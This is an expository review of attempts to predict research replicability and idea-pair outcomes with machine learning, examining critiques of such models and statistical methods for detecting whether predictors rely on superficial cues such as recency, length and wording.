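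Lee, a philosopher of science, objects to the 2020 model's labels, which record each replication team's own verdict. The teams nearly always judged a replication successful when the new result was statistically significant in the same direction as the original. But a small replication can find an effect as large as the original and still miss significance. When the original and new data are pooled instead, 68% of the findings in the same project hold up. A model could therefore predict the verdict correctly but misjudge how much confidence the finding deserves.

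Wu and colleagues also argued that their model tracked the strength of the research. They removed p-values and sample sizes from the texts before training. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect, so a low one is better evidence.) The model's scores still correlated with both, at −0.42 for p-values and 0.31 for sample sizes, so papers with stronger statistics tended to get higher scores.

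But the model could have produced these correlations without assessing any individual study. Words like "infant" and "caregiver" identify a paper as developmental psychology, where samples are often small because children are hard to recruit. If the model gave low scores to papers containing such words, its scores would correlate with sample size. They might be right about the field on average, but they wouldn't help predict which of two infant studies is more likely to replicate.

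This matters for Wu and colleagues' conclusions about psychology as a whole. They estimated that 55% of research on personality would replicate, compared with 36% in developmental psychology, and that experiments replicate less often than other kinds of study. A paper's vocabulary indicates both its subfield and the type of study. If the model had learned these distinctions from 388 papers, its scores for 14,126 papers would partly repeat the pattern in those 388.

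### Duplicate papers and noun counts

For *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) got the data and parts of the code from Wu and colleagues and rebuilt the model in another programming language. They found 37 duplicate entries among the 388 papers, and three papers with conflicting labels because several teams had tried to replicate them and got different results. They then trained a second version without these 40 entries, using only TF-IDF and a random forest, and tuned its settings.

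| | Wu and colleagues | Direct rebuild | Cleaned and retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 388 | 388 | 348 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 63% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Correlation with p-value | −0.42 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| Correlation with sample size | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Correlation with number of nouns | not reported | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Duplicates can inflate a model's accuracy. If one copy of a paper is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model can match the text and repeat the label. If each of the 37 duplicates copies a different entry, and the original model got all 74 of these entries right this way, its accuracy on the other 314 would be about 60%.

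The cleaned version's 70% accuracy makes this worst case less likely, since a similar model did as well without the duplicates. The worst case remains possible, because Mottelson and Kontogiorgos changed the model as well as the data, and tuning on so few papers can itself inflate accuracy. The differences between the three versions are also small for samples of this size. Even if all 388 papers served as test cases, a 95% interval around 68% would run from about 63% to 73%. Cleaning the data did notably raise one of the main results, the estimated replication rate for developmental psychology.

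Mottelson and Kontogiorgos also checked whether the rebuilt model's scores correlated with 220 measures of language, such as the number of nouns. Seventy-five correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance would produce about 11. After they corrected for the number of tests, five remained significant. Their example is the number of named entities (names of things such as people, places and organisations), with a correlation of −0.45. They conclude that the model learns from language style, which may differ between subfields.

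The drop from 75 correlations to five weakens their case less than it seems to. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 220. With their sample of 100 papers, a correlation then has to exceed about 0.36 to count as significant, instead of about 0.20. The correlation of 0.29 with the number of nouns would fail that test, but this doesn't mean it is zero. However, the 75 correlations are not independent, because a longer text has more nouns, verbs and named entities, and a single difference in length could therefore produce dozens of correlations.

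A correlation between style and a model's scores suggests that the model relies on style, but cannot prove it. The scores also correlated with p-values, which the model cannot have used because they had been removed from the texts. Scores can likewise correlate with noun counts because both depend on something else, such as how fully the authors describe their procedure. Showing that a model relies on a feature requires changing only that feature and checking whether the score changes. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos did not do this. They also treated the number of nouns as unrelated to replicability without checking whether it differed between the studies that replicated and those that failed.

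### The second letter and the reply

*The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (Crockett, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a second letter in the same issue of *PNAS*, objected to the whole approach. Its first objection was that such a small sample may exaggerate a model's accuracy "just as underpowered samples inflate false-positive findings" (quoted in Lee). Accuracy measured on a hundred papers can easily be five points too high by luck, and researchers are more likely to publish a model that seems to work.

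Two of the letter's five signatories, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, set out the other objections in *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. The 14,126 papers came from different journals and subfields than the 388, and a model's accuracy can change a great deal when the data change a little. Wu and colleagues had recommended the model for studies that are especially hard to repeat, such as those that run for years, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these are the least like the training data. They also warn that authors could easily game a score based on wording, especially if funding depended on it.

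Wu and colleagues answered both letters in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (2023). According to their opponents' account in AI Snake Oil, they did not engage with the substance of the second letter and complained about one of its citations. The same account mentions their main evidence that the model transfers to new material, which came from training it on one subfield and testing it on another.

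That is a reasonable test of whether the model relies on subfield vocabulary, because a model that had only learned which subfields replicate poorly could not apply this to a subfield absent from its training data. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the training papers differ from the rest in other ways, since they come from prestigious journals and somebody thought each one important enough to repeat. The objection about prestige is weak here because the 14,126 papers also come from leading journals. The objection about selection is stronger, because no test within the 388 papers can show how the model does on papers that nobody chose to replicate.

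### Wording as a sign of the authors' confidence

Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024) examined whether style might be a legitimate clue, a question neither letter addressed, in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*. They collected 299 studies, mostly from psychology, that other researchers had tried to replicate, with success in 42% of cases. For each study they recorded an unusually long list of other facts, including the p-value, the effect size, the number of participants, the topic keywords, the authors' seniority and the citation count. They then tested whether adding the text improved on predictions made from these facts alone.

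Adding the text of the study improved predictions slightly. Over 10,000 random divisions into training and test sets, the average AUC rose from 0.696 with the facts alone to 0.725 with the text added. This means that, given a random pair of one study that replicated and one that didn't, the model ranked them correctly about three more times in every hundred. The combined model beat the facts-only model in 70% of the divisions, and the text by itself did about as well as all the facts together. The gain was much larger, from 0.673 to 0.820, when Herzenstein and colleagues trained on articles from before 2012 and tested on later ones, but that test used a single set of 63 studies.

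Herzenstein and colleagues also compared the wording of studies that did and didn't replicate. Those that replicated had more quantifying words ("each", "more"), more expressions of certainty and more verbs in the present tense. Those that didn't replicate were more abstract and more positive in tone, and used "we" and the future tense more. Many of these differences are not statistically significant on their own, and the researchers stress that their sample is small. Their explanation is that authors have a sense of how solid each study is, and that this affects how they write it up.

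A paper's wording could plausibly predict whether its findings replicate because authors know things that the published statistics leave out. One team may have found an effect in every pilot study, and another may have found it once, after trying several analyses. Both can report the same p-value, but the first team has more reason to write confidently.

To hold the authors and the topic constant, Herzenstein and colleagues compared studies within the same article. Six articles contained at least one study that replicated and one that did not. Of 62 measures of language, 26 differed by at least a medium amount between the two kinds of study, and 20 of those 26 differed in the same direction as in the full sample. This is suggestive, but six articles are very few and many of the measures overlap. The studies that replicated also had lower p-values and larger effects, so the authors may have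 written about them differently because of those numbers, which any reader could see.

If the explanation is right, wording is hard to classify as either an irrelevant cue or one that depends on context. Rewriting a paper would not change whether its finding replicates, so wording is irrelevant in the same sense as the word "pizza" in a restaurant review. But the connection between "pizza" and the outcome is an accident of who wrote the reviews, while wording is connected with replication because strong evidence makes authors confident, which affects their prose. A predictor that uses wording would be right for a good reason, and could stay right on new papers as long as people keep writing the way they do now.

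Wording is easy to fake. Replacing "may" with "does" takes almost no effort and leaves the study as it was, whereas raising a sample from 50 participants to 500 costs money and usually does make a study more reliable. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, had already cautioned that their model found correlations rather than causes, so changing research practices to suit it could have unknown consequences. Herzenstein and colleagues likewise expect that the signal may change once authors hear about it, and recommend recalibrating the model as new replications come in.

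Relying on this cue creates another problem for an outcome predictor, even if nobody tries to fool it. Psychologists write their papers after seeing their results, but a researcher proposing an untested method has no results yet. If any of the confidence that comes from knowing the results remains in the summaries of published methods, it could help a predictor on the test pairs but would be missing from a real proposal.

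### Later attempts to predict replication

The US defence research agency DARPA funded a much larger effort, SCORE, involving hundreds of scientists. It began about seven years ago (The New York Times, 2026) and aimed in part to build AI systems for assessing whether studies hold up. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) evaluated the three resulting systems in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*. The methods included simulated prediction markets, models based on interpretable features of a paper, and analysis of the structure of its arguments. The systems matched the distribution of expert judgments modestly well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not.

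This result is weaker evidence against text-based prediction than it seems, because the designers built the systems to predict what experts would think of a claim and had only a limited set of actual replication outcomes. A system that predicted the experts' opinions perfectly would also repeat their mistakes.

Training on outcomes did not immediately solve the problem. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained the simulated traders of a prediction market on 402 replication outcomes, using 41 features of each paper, ranging from its statistics to its authors and journal. They tested the market on 30 claims from SCORE. According to a preprint review on PREreview, the market without human traders predicted that all 30 would replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports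 that only 151 of 274 claims replicated in SCORE as a whole.

More recent systems have done better. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) asked teams to estimate the probability that each of 132 SCORE claims would replicate. The organisers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and none of the ten teams beat 0.25, the score for answering 0.5 every time. The organisers then released the outcomes as additional training data, and in the second round all 15 teams beat 0.25 on 130 new claims (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*). About 78% of the claims that the teams rated in their top fifth replicated, against 33% of those in the bottom fifth.

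The claims in the third round came from a different project, on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only eight of the 15 teams beat 0.25, though 61% of the top-rated claims replicated, compared with 29% of the bottom-rated ones. The teams could still rank claims, but their probabilities were less accurate. This may have been because some of what they had learned was specific to SCORE, because fewer claims replicated (46%, against 55% in the second round), or because there were only 41 claims. All three rounds count each team's best set of predictions, which makes the results look somewhat better. The teams also received effect sizes and p-values where these were available, so the results do not show how well replication can be predicted from wording alone.

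## Splitting the test set by a suspected cue

Mottelson and Kontogiorgos looked for cues in psychology papers by correlating a model's scores with features of the text. These correlations don't show whether a feature ever leads the model to a wrong answer. Researchers can check this more directly with idea pairs, because every pair has a known winner. They pick a suspected cue, such as recency, and split the test pairs by whether it points to the winner. A predictor that tends to pick newer ideas should do well on pairs that the newer idea won and badly on pairs that the older idea won.

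The pairs in which the cue points to the winner form the supported subset, and those in which it points to the loser form the unsupported subset. Ties, such as two ideas from the same year, are best set aside because the cue points to neither idea. The accuracy gap is the accuracy on the supported subset minus the accuracy on the unsupported subset. If the cue is which idea is newer, a predictor that always picked the newer idea would score 100% on the supported subset and 0% on the unsupported subset, a gap of 100 points.

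### What the gap measures

Suppose that a predictor follows the cue on a randomly chosen share $r$ of the pairs, and judges the rest by their substance, with accuracy $q$. On supported pairs the cue always gives the right answer, and on unsupported pairs it always gives the wrong one. The two accuracies are therefore

$$A_{\text{supported}} = r + (1-r)\,q \qquad\quad A_{\text{unsupported}} = (1-r)\,q$$

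and subtracting one from the other leaves

$$A_{\text{supported}} - A_{\text{unsupported}} = r$$

In this simple model, the gap equals $r$, the share of pairs on which the predictor follows the cue. Dividing the accuracy on unsupported pairs by $1-r$ gives $q$.

The model also explains why overall accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on a cue. If a share $s$ of the test pairs is supported, overall accuracy is $rs + (1-r)q$. A predictor with $r = 0.3$ and $q = 0.7$ scores 79% on supported pairs and 49% on unsupported ones. If the cue points to the winner in three quarters of the test pairs, its overall accuracy is 71.5%, slightly above the 70% it would score by judging every pair by substance. On new pairs in which the cue is right only half the time, it would score 64%.

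### Recency and length in the two main studies

Wen and colleagues ran this test on their fine-tuned GPT-4.1 system. For recency, they divided the test pairs into three groups: pairs where the newer idea won, pairs where the older idea won, and pairs whose ideas appeared within three months of each other. They report that accuracy is not sensitive to recency. For length, they found a slight bias towards longer descriptions, although the system could still recognise complicated ideas that don't work.

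One of the cues that a language model proposed for further tests, a more detailed and technical description, is close to length. The system was right on 77.9% of the pairs in which the winner had this cue and on 70.6% of the others. In the simple model, that gap corresponds to following the cue on about 7% of pairs. With 1,585 test pairs, such a gap is uncertain by at least four points either way, so "slight" seems a fair description.

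Mule and colleagues found much more sensitivity to recency. Their Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned directly on the labels, scored 84.9% when the newer idea had won, 69.7% when the older idea had won, and 65.4% when both ideas came from the same year. The gap between newer and older winners is 15.2 points, so

$$r \approx 0.15 \qquad\quad q \approx \frac{0.697}{1 - 0.152} \approx 0.82$$

A predictor would get the first two of these scores if it followed the date on about 15% of pairs and was right on 82% of the rest.

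Their introduction nevertheless describes the models as robust to recency, length and other cues, "suggesting genuine task understanding rather than learning superficial heuristics". In the appendix, they call the recency bias statistically significant and defend it as a reflection of scientific progress. This defence may justify using the date, but it is not evidence that the model ignores the date.

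A gap in accuracy also doesn't show whether using the cue is a mistake. Suppose a predictor is certain and correct about 60% of pairs and has no information about the other 40%. If it guesses at random on those, it scores 80% overall, with no gap. If it picks the newer idea instead, and the newer idea wins 72% of the time, its overall accuracy rises to 89%. But it scores 100% when the newer idea wins and 60% when the older one does, a gap of 40 points. Using the date this way is sensible as long as newer ideas keep winning more often.

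Mule and colleagues' model may also use the date mainly when it is unsure. Fine-tuning should discourage following the date on pairs chosen at random, because that would replace judgments that are right 82% of the time with a rule that is right only 72% of the time. Using the date only in doubtful cases, however, can improve accuracy. If the model does this, its accuracy would be below 82% when judging every pair by substance.

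Only one of the two teams found a large recency gap, perhaps because the date predicts the result better on a leaderboard than within a single paper. A predictor trained on leaderboard pairs would then be more likely to learn to rely on the date.

Mule and colleagues' results for length depend on how they trained the model. The version fine-tuned directly on labels scored 78.5% when the longer description had won and 75.8% when the shorter one had. They also trained versions that write out reasoning before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and is rewarded for correct ones. The version trained only with reinforcement learning scored 78.7% when the longer description had won and 66.3% otherwise. Under the simple model, this gap implies that it followed length on about 12% of pairs.

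Scientific progress doesn't justify a preference for longer descriptions, because the longer description wins only about half the time in both the training and the test pairs. A model that follows length instead of judging the pair would therefore perform close to chance. Mule and colleagues suggest that rewarding only right and wrong answers may inadvertently reinforce a preference for length.

The length gap of this version also shrinks as pairs get easier. It is 19.9 points on hard pairs (those whose two methods scored about one standard deviation apart), 2.5 points on medium pairs and 0.4 on easy ones. The simple model assumes a single value of $r$, but this version seems to rely on length mainly when the methods are hard to tell apart. The overall gap of 12 points therefore understates its reliance on length in the closest comparisons, where a research group would probably most want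 advice.

### How precise the gaps are

A gap can arise by chance, especially if one subset is small. Each subset's accuracy has a standard error, which measures how much it would vary between test sets of the same size. For an accuracy $A$ on $n$ independent pairs, it is $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. The two subsets contain different pairs, so the squares of their standard errors add up. For the recency gap of the directly fine-tuned model, this gives

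$$\sqrt{\frac{0.849 \times 0.151}{482} + \frac{0.697 \times 0.303}{185}} \approx 0.0375$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 8 to 23 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 185 pairs that the older idea won.

Each pair must count only once in this calculation. Mule and colleagues present every pair in both orders and list 964 and 370 cases for these two subsets. Under their scoring rule, either both presentations of a pair are right or both are wrong, so the second adds no information. Treating the two presentations as independent would shrink the interval to between 10 and 20 points.

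They avoid this error by using a paired bootstrap to estimate uncertainty. They draw 869 pairs at random from the 869 test pairs, returning each pair before the next draw, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. The two orders of a pair always stay together. They then calculate the gap in the new sample and repeat the procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps form the confidence interval. The p-value is twice the share of samples in which the gap has the opposite sign.

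The bootstrap interval for the directly fine-tuned model's length gap is −2.8 to 8.3 points, close to the formula's −2.9 to 8.3. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages like these. Mule and colleagues take the interval as confirmation that this model is robust to length, but the interval is also consistent with a predictor that follows length on 8% of pairs.

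Their recency bootstrap reports a gap of 17.5 points for the directly fine-tuned model. This matches the subset accuracies only if the bootstrap compares newer winners with older winners and same-year pairs combined, not with older winners alone. Excluding the same-year pairs changes the results for several versions of the model. The intervals in the table come from the formula above.

| How Qwen3-8B learned | Newer won | Older won | Same year | Newer minus older (95% interval) | Newer minus all others |
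|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.9% | 69.7% | 65.4% | +15.2 (8 to 23) | +17.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 77.6% | 73.0% | 60.9% | +4.6 (−3 to 12) | +10.9 |
| Reasoning from papers, then reinforcement learning (DAPO algorithm) | 78.2% | 60.5% | 64.9% | +17.7 (10 to 26) | +15.4 |
| Reasoning from papers, then reinforcement learning (Dr. GRPO algorithm) | 76.1% | 73.0% | 58.4% | +3.1 (−4 to 11) | +10.7 |
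| Reasoning written by GPT-5, then reinforcement learning | 71.6% | 78.9% | 53.5% | −7.3 (−14 to 0) | +6.0 |

Mule and colleagues conclude that every version except the last has a significant recency bias. When same-year pairs are excluded, only two versions clearly do. The version that first learned from GPT-5's reasoning does better when the older idea won. Its gap in the published comparison is positive only because it does so poorly on same-year pairs.

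These intervals assume that the pairs are independent, which is not quite true because pairs share ideas. The test set contains 869 pairs but at most 693 ideas, so each idea appears in at least 2.5 pairs on average. If the predictor overrates one method, it may get all of that method's pairs wrong. Miller describes the same problem in reading tests with several questions about each passage. In his examples, accounting for the groups made the standard error 1.1 to 3 times as large.

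*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true values about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. The directly fine-tuned model's recency gap would still be significant if its standard error were 1.7 times as large, but not if it were 2.5 times as large. Because the article uses several paraphrases of each question, it resamples whole questions. The equivalent for idea pairs would be to resample whole leaderboards, although this would not fully solve the problem because some ideas appear on more than one.

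### When one subset is harder

The simple model also assumes that supported and unsupported pairs are equally hard to judge by substance. If the predictor's accuracy on substance is $q_S$ for supported pairs and $q_U$ for unsupported ones, the gap becomes

$$r + (1-r)(q_S - q_U)$$

A predictor that ignores the date could therefore have a recency gap of 15 points, if it judged 85% of pairs correctly when the newer method won but only 70% when the older one won. This could easily happen. An older method may beat a newer one because its developers used a larger model or tuned it more carefully, and a description of the idea would not mention either.

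Unequal difficulty can also hide reliance on a cue. A predictor with $r = 0.15$, $q_S = 0.70$ and $q_U = 0.876$ would score about 74.5% on both subsets and appear to ignore the cue. This might have happened in Wen and colleagues' recency test. Their retrieval agent can probably find more research on an established method than on a new one, so pairs in which the older idea won may be easier to judge. They don't report checking for this.

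The same-year pairs suggest that difficulty varies a great deal within Mule and colleagues' test set. The date can't help with these pairs. Even if a predictor guessed wherever it would otherwise have followed the date, and made the same guess in both orders, its accuracy would be midway between its scores for newer and older winners, at about 77%. The directly fine-tuned model scored 65.4%, with a 95% interval from 59% to 72%. Reliance on the date cannot explain a score this low, since losing a cue should do less harm than being misled by it.

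Same-year pairs are more often in the hard tier (73%, compared with 52% of other pairs), but adjusting for this would raise their score only to about 68%. Methods from the same year may also be more alike, which would make them harder to tell apart from their descriptions. All five versions of the model scored lower on same-year pairs than on pairs that the newer idea had won. A research group choosing between two current proposals should therefore expect accuracy closer to 65% than to the overall 77%.

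Zheng and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity when they tested whether language models simply pick the more complex of two solutions. Accuracy rose with the difference in complexity, which could mean either that the model relied on complexity or that very different solutions are easier to compare. A more useful finding was that the model beat the complexity rule even when the two solutions were about equally complex, since a preference for complexity could not have helped much in those cases.

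Researchers who compare a system's accuracy across groups of people have studied unequal difficulty for longer. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) describes an evaluation of face recognition by the US standards agency NIST. The systems more often failed to match two photos of the same person when that person was Asian than when they were Black or white. NIST noted that the time between the two photos might have differed across groups, which could account for the disparity.

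Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor generally has different accuracies in different groups if the groups' data differ. They warn that equal accuracy is an unreliable sign of fairness. They recommend choosing a variable that might explain the difference, then reweighting the comparison so that both groups have the same distribution of it. On US census data, controlling for people's recorded characteristics explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups for predictions of income than for predictions of enrolment in public health insurance.

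The same method can match idea pairs on difficulty. Among the pairs that the older idea won, 106 are hard, 67 medium and 12 easy. The pairs that the newer idea won include a larger share of easy ones. Giving the newer winners the same mix as the older winners changes the directly fine-tuned model's accuracy on them from 84.9% to

$$\frac{106 \times 79.6 + 67 \times 90.5 + 12 \times 89.0}{185} \approx 84.2\%$$

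The recency gap shrinks by less than one point, to a little over 14. So difficulty, as measured by the distance between the two methods' scores, explains very little of the gap.

The gap is 17.3 points for hard pairs, 6.9 for medium pairs and 30.7 for easy pairs. The hard tier is better evidence than the easy tier, with 106 older winners and an interval from about 7 to 28 points. Mule and colleagues single out the easy tier in their main text as the one where most of their models have a high recency bias, but it has only 12 older winners. The model got seven of them right, and one more correct answer would reduce the gap by eight points.

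Pairs in which the older idea won are not hard for every model. The version that first learned from GPT-5's reasoning got 78.9% of them right, nine points more than the directly fine-tuned model, even though its overall accuracy is eight points lower. Difficulty alone is therefore less likely to explain the 15-point gap. However, a preference for older ideas would also raise that version's score on these pairs, so the comparison shows only that the two models use signs of age differently, not how much each relies on the date.

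Matching balances only the differences that researchers have measured, and the distance between two scores does not show whether the descriptions omit the decisive detail. Matching on too much can also hide the reliance that researchers are testing for. Suppose a predictor identifies newer ideas by their use of large pretrained models, and researchers compare only pairs in which both ideas use one. The gap may vanish because the clue no longer distinguishes the two ideas, even though the predictor would still rely on it elsewhere. Pfohl and colleagues similarly warn that, after controlling for all the information a model receives, a badly fitted model can look just like the best possible one.

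Cues also overlap, so an accuracy gap between subsets may come from a different cue than the one used to split them. Newer methods are often more complex and specialised, so a predictor that relies on complexity could show a gap when the pairs are split by recency. Researchers could split the pairs by several cues at once, but the subsets would quickly become very small. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a way to estimate accuracy for groups with fewer than 25 cases, by fitting one statistical model to all the groups instead of treating each separately. Such a regression could help separate recency from complexity, unless the two cues point to the same idea in nearly every test pair, which would leave too little information to tell which one the predictor follows.

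## Letting a language model propose the cues to test

Wen and colleagues chose recency, length and famous lab names for their first stress tests because these cues might mislead human experts. A model fine-tuned on thousands of labels could have picked up other cues that no expert would think of. The team therefore had a language model compare the ideas their system preferred with those it rejected and suggest how the two groups differ. They then split the test set by each suggested difference.

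### From five pairs to 289 hypotheses

The method comes from Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, who automated a common kind of exploratory research. Doctors comparing two drugs might read some patients' reports, suspect that patients on drug A mention paranoia more often, and go through the remaining reports to check. In the automated version, a language model reads a few texts from each of two collections and proposes differences. A second model then judges whether each proposed description is true of individual texts. The validity of a description $h$ is

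$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h,x)]$$

where $T(h,x)$ is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that $h$ is true of the text $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a collection. If 40% of the reports on drug A mention paranoia and 10% of those on drug B do, the validity is 0.3. Zhong and colleagues kept half of each collection out of the search, so that people could check the discoveries on fresh texts.

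Wen and colleagues adapted this to idea pairs. They drew five test pairs at random, put the ideas their system preferred in Group A and the rejected ones in Group B, and asked a language model how the groups differ. They repeated this 500 times to get 500 hypotheses. For each hypothesis, they then asked a language model whether the winning idea in each test pair fits the hypothesis better than the losing one. Pairs with a yes answer formed the supported subset, and the rest formed the unsupported subset. They dropped every hypothesis that held in fewer than 25% or more than 75% of the pairs, which left 289.

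They flagged a hypothesis if the system's accuracy on the unsupported subset fell below 62%, which is 15 points below its overall accuracy of 77%. This happened for 34 hypotheses, and they counted the other 255 as cleared. The table shows the averages and shortened versions of six of the eight hypotheses they print.

| How Group A differs from Group B | Supported | Unsupported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
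| New conceptual frameworks for learning representations and transferring knowledge | 81.6% | 61.2% | 20.4 |
| Focus on specific domains or tasks, with detailed mechanisms for unique problems | 80.6% | 62.0% | 18.6 |
| Architectures and training strategies tailored to specific data or tasks | 83.2% | 64.6% | 18.6 |
| Focus on specific application areas or tasks, not broad methods | 79.2% | 73.0% | 6.2 |
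| New model architectures, not practical improvements | 81.2% | 73.5% | 7.7 |
| Advanced probabilistic and mathematical techniques | 79.7% | 73.8% | 5.9 |
| *Average of the 34 flagged hypotheses* | 82.1% | 61.3% | 20.8 |
| *Average of the 255 cleared hypotheses* | 81.1% | 69.4% | 11.7 |
| *Average of all 289* | 81.3% | 68.5% | 12.8 |

The small gap for mathematical techniques is a good sign, because Wen and colleagues found that mathematically complex but ineffective ideas often misled their human experts. The unsupported accuracies are also far too high for a system that relied on only one of these cues.

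### How large a gap counts as a failure

A cleared cue can still have an effect. The cleared hypotheses have an average gap of 11.7 points, while the 95% margin of error on a single gap is only about five points for a typical split. In the simple model of cue-following, an 11.7-point gap corresponds to following the cue on about 12% of pairs.

The threshold also treats cues differently depending on how often they point to the winner. If a share $s$ of the test pairs is supported, then

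$$A_{\text{overall}} = A_{\text{unsupported}} + s\,(A_{\text{supported}} - A_{\text{unsupported}})$$

With an overall accuracy of 77%, unsupported accuracy falls below the 62% threshold only if the gap between supported and unsupported accuracy exceeds $15/s$ points, where $s$ is the share of pairs in which the cue holds. The gap must exceed 20 points for a cue that holds in three quarters of the pairs, and 30 points for one that holds in half. A cue that holds in fewer than about 39% of pairs can never fall below the threshold, because accuracy on supported pairs would have to exceed 100%. Two hypotheses in the table have the same gap of 18.6 points, but unsupported accuracy is right at the threshold for one and more than two points above it for the other.

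Rearranging the formula gives the average share of cases in which a cue points to the winner, $(77 - 68.5)/12.8$, or about two thirds. This figure is rough, because the same calculation gives more than 75% for three of the eight hypotheses that Wen and colleagues print, and their filter should have excluded those. The system's accuracy in these tests may therefore have been slightly below 77%. At 76%, the average share would be 59%. Either way, a rule that always followed a typical cue from this list would do much worse than the system.

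The filter, however, removed the cues that would make the best shortcuts. A cue that pointed to the winner in 80% of pairs would by itself be more accurate than the fine-tuned system, but Wen and colleagues would have dropped it before testing. The flagged hypotheses hold in an estimated 71% to 75% of pairs, just under the limit. This is partly because the threshold makes such cues easier to flag, but it suggests that some of the discarded hypotheses would have been flagged too.

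An upper limit is useful because it keeps both subsets reasonably large and removes descriptions so vague that they fit almost any idea. But a cue that held in 90% of pairs would still leave 158 unsupported pairs, enough to estimate accuracy to within about eight percentage points. Wen and colleagues could have reported the hypotheses above the limit separately.

### Differences of substance among the hypotheses

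The system is usually right, so most of the ideas it prefers are winners. In a random sample of five pairs, at least four of the preferred ideas would be winners about two thirds of the time. The language model that proposes hypotheses is therefore mostly comparing winners with losers, and it may name a real reason why the winners won. Wen and colleagues asked it only how the groups differ and did not tell it they were looking for superficial cues, so nothing in the prompt told it to leave out real reasons.

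Many of the hypotheses are about substance, such as whether a method is tailored to its task. Even a good predictor would do worse on pairs where the tailored method lost.

Wen and colleagues make this argument about their flagged hypotheses, many of which describe the preferred ideas as more complex or more specialized. They write that recognising a complex or specialized idea that doesn't work is "inherently more challenging", so an accuracy above 61% on such pairs is not trivial. This is plausible, but they could say the same if the system gave complexity too much weight. Testing a second predictor could help to distinguish these explanations. If untuned GPT-4.1 also did about 20 points worse when the more specialized idea lost, fine-tuning would be a less likely cause of the gap. Wen and colleagues report these results only for the fine-tuned system.

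Drawing the five pairs only from the system's mistakes would also help. The system got about 365 of the test pairs wrong, and in most of these it presumably preferred the losing idea in both orders. A feature that these losing ideas share is a better candidate for a misleading cue than a feature of the preferred ideas in general. Zhong and colleagues used their method similarly on two models for natural language inference. They found that the examples only the first model got right differed from those only the second got right in how informal the language was.

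### How the wording of the check affects the gap

The checking model always judges whether the *winning* idea fits the description better. If it says no, the pair goes into the unsupported subset, even if both ideas fit equally well. This can make reliance on a cue look smaller than it is. Suppose a predictor follows a cue on 20% of the pairs in which the ideas differ on it, and judges all other pairs by substance with 80% accuracy. Its accuracy is 84% when the cue points to the winner, 64% when it points to the loser and 80% when the ideas don't differ on it. If the ideas don't differ in half of the unsupported pairs, accuracy on that subset is 72%, so the measured gap between the subsets is 12 points instead of 20.

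The fixed wording can cause another problem. The prompt that Wen and colleagues print always puts the losing idea first, so if the checking model tends to answer yes, or to favour the second idea, a cue would seem to point to the winner more often than it does. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, a study of chatbot answers, by having the checking model pick which of two answers shows a feature more strongly, or neither.

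The results also depend on how the hypothesis is phrased. Two hypotheses in the table have almost the same meaning, that the preferred ideas focus on specific tasks, but one has a gap of 18.6 points and the other 6.2. The first also includes detailed mechanisms, so the checking model may have based its answers partly on those. Short hypotheses that each cover one feature would be easier to check and interpret.

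Such overlap makes the count of 255 cleared hypotheses less impressive. If 50 of the 289 hypotheses are versions of "more specialized", they amount to one test repeated 50 times. Zhong and colleagues had the same problem with airline reviews, where their system reported rude staff twice in different words. It would be hard for a predictor to follow hundreds of unrelated cues on 12% of pairs each, so much of the average gap probably comes from a few differences that many hypotheses share, or from pairs that are hard for other reasons.

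### Proposals that fit the choices but don't explain them

Researchers have since developed several ways to find cues automatically, mostly for reward models, which score chatbot answers. Many of these methods edit an answer to add or remove the proposed feature and measure whether the score changes, rather than only splitting a test set.

Plausible cues proposed by a language model often fail when tested by editing the text. In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o suggested features that might explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. A second language model then added each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. For three reward models, only 35% to 38% of the features both raised the score when added and lowered it when removed. Yet the same suggestions correctly predicted the reward model's preferred answer in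 75% to 79% of cases.

A description can therefore match a model's choices without identifying what drives them. Clumsy edits may explain some of the failures, but many of the 289 hypotheses could have the same weakness, since Wen and colleagues tested them only by splitting the data. He and colleagues also trained smaller models to propose features, using the results of such edits as feedback. The share of proposed features that worked in both directions rose to between 38% and 48%.

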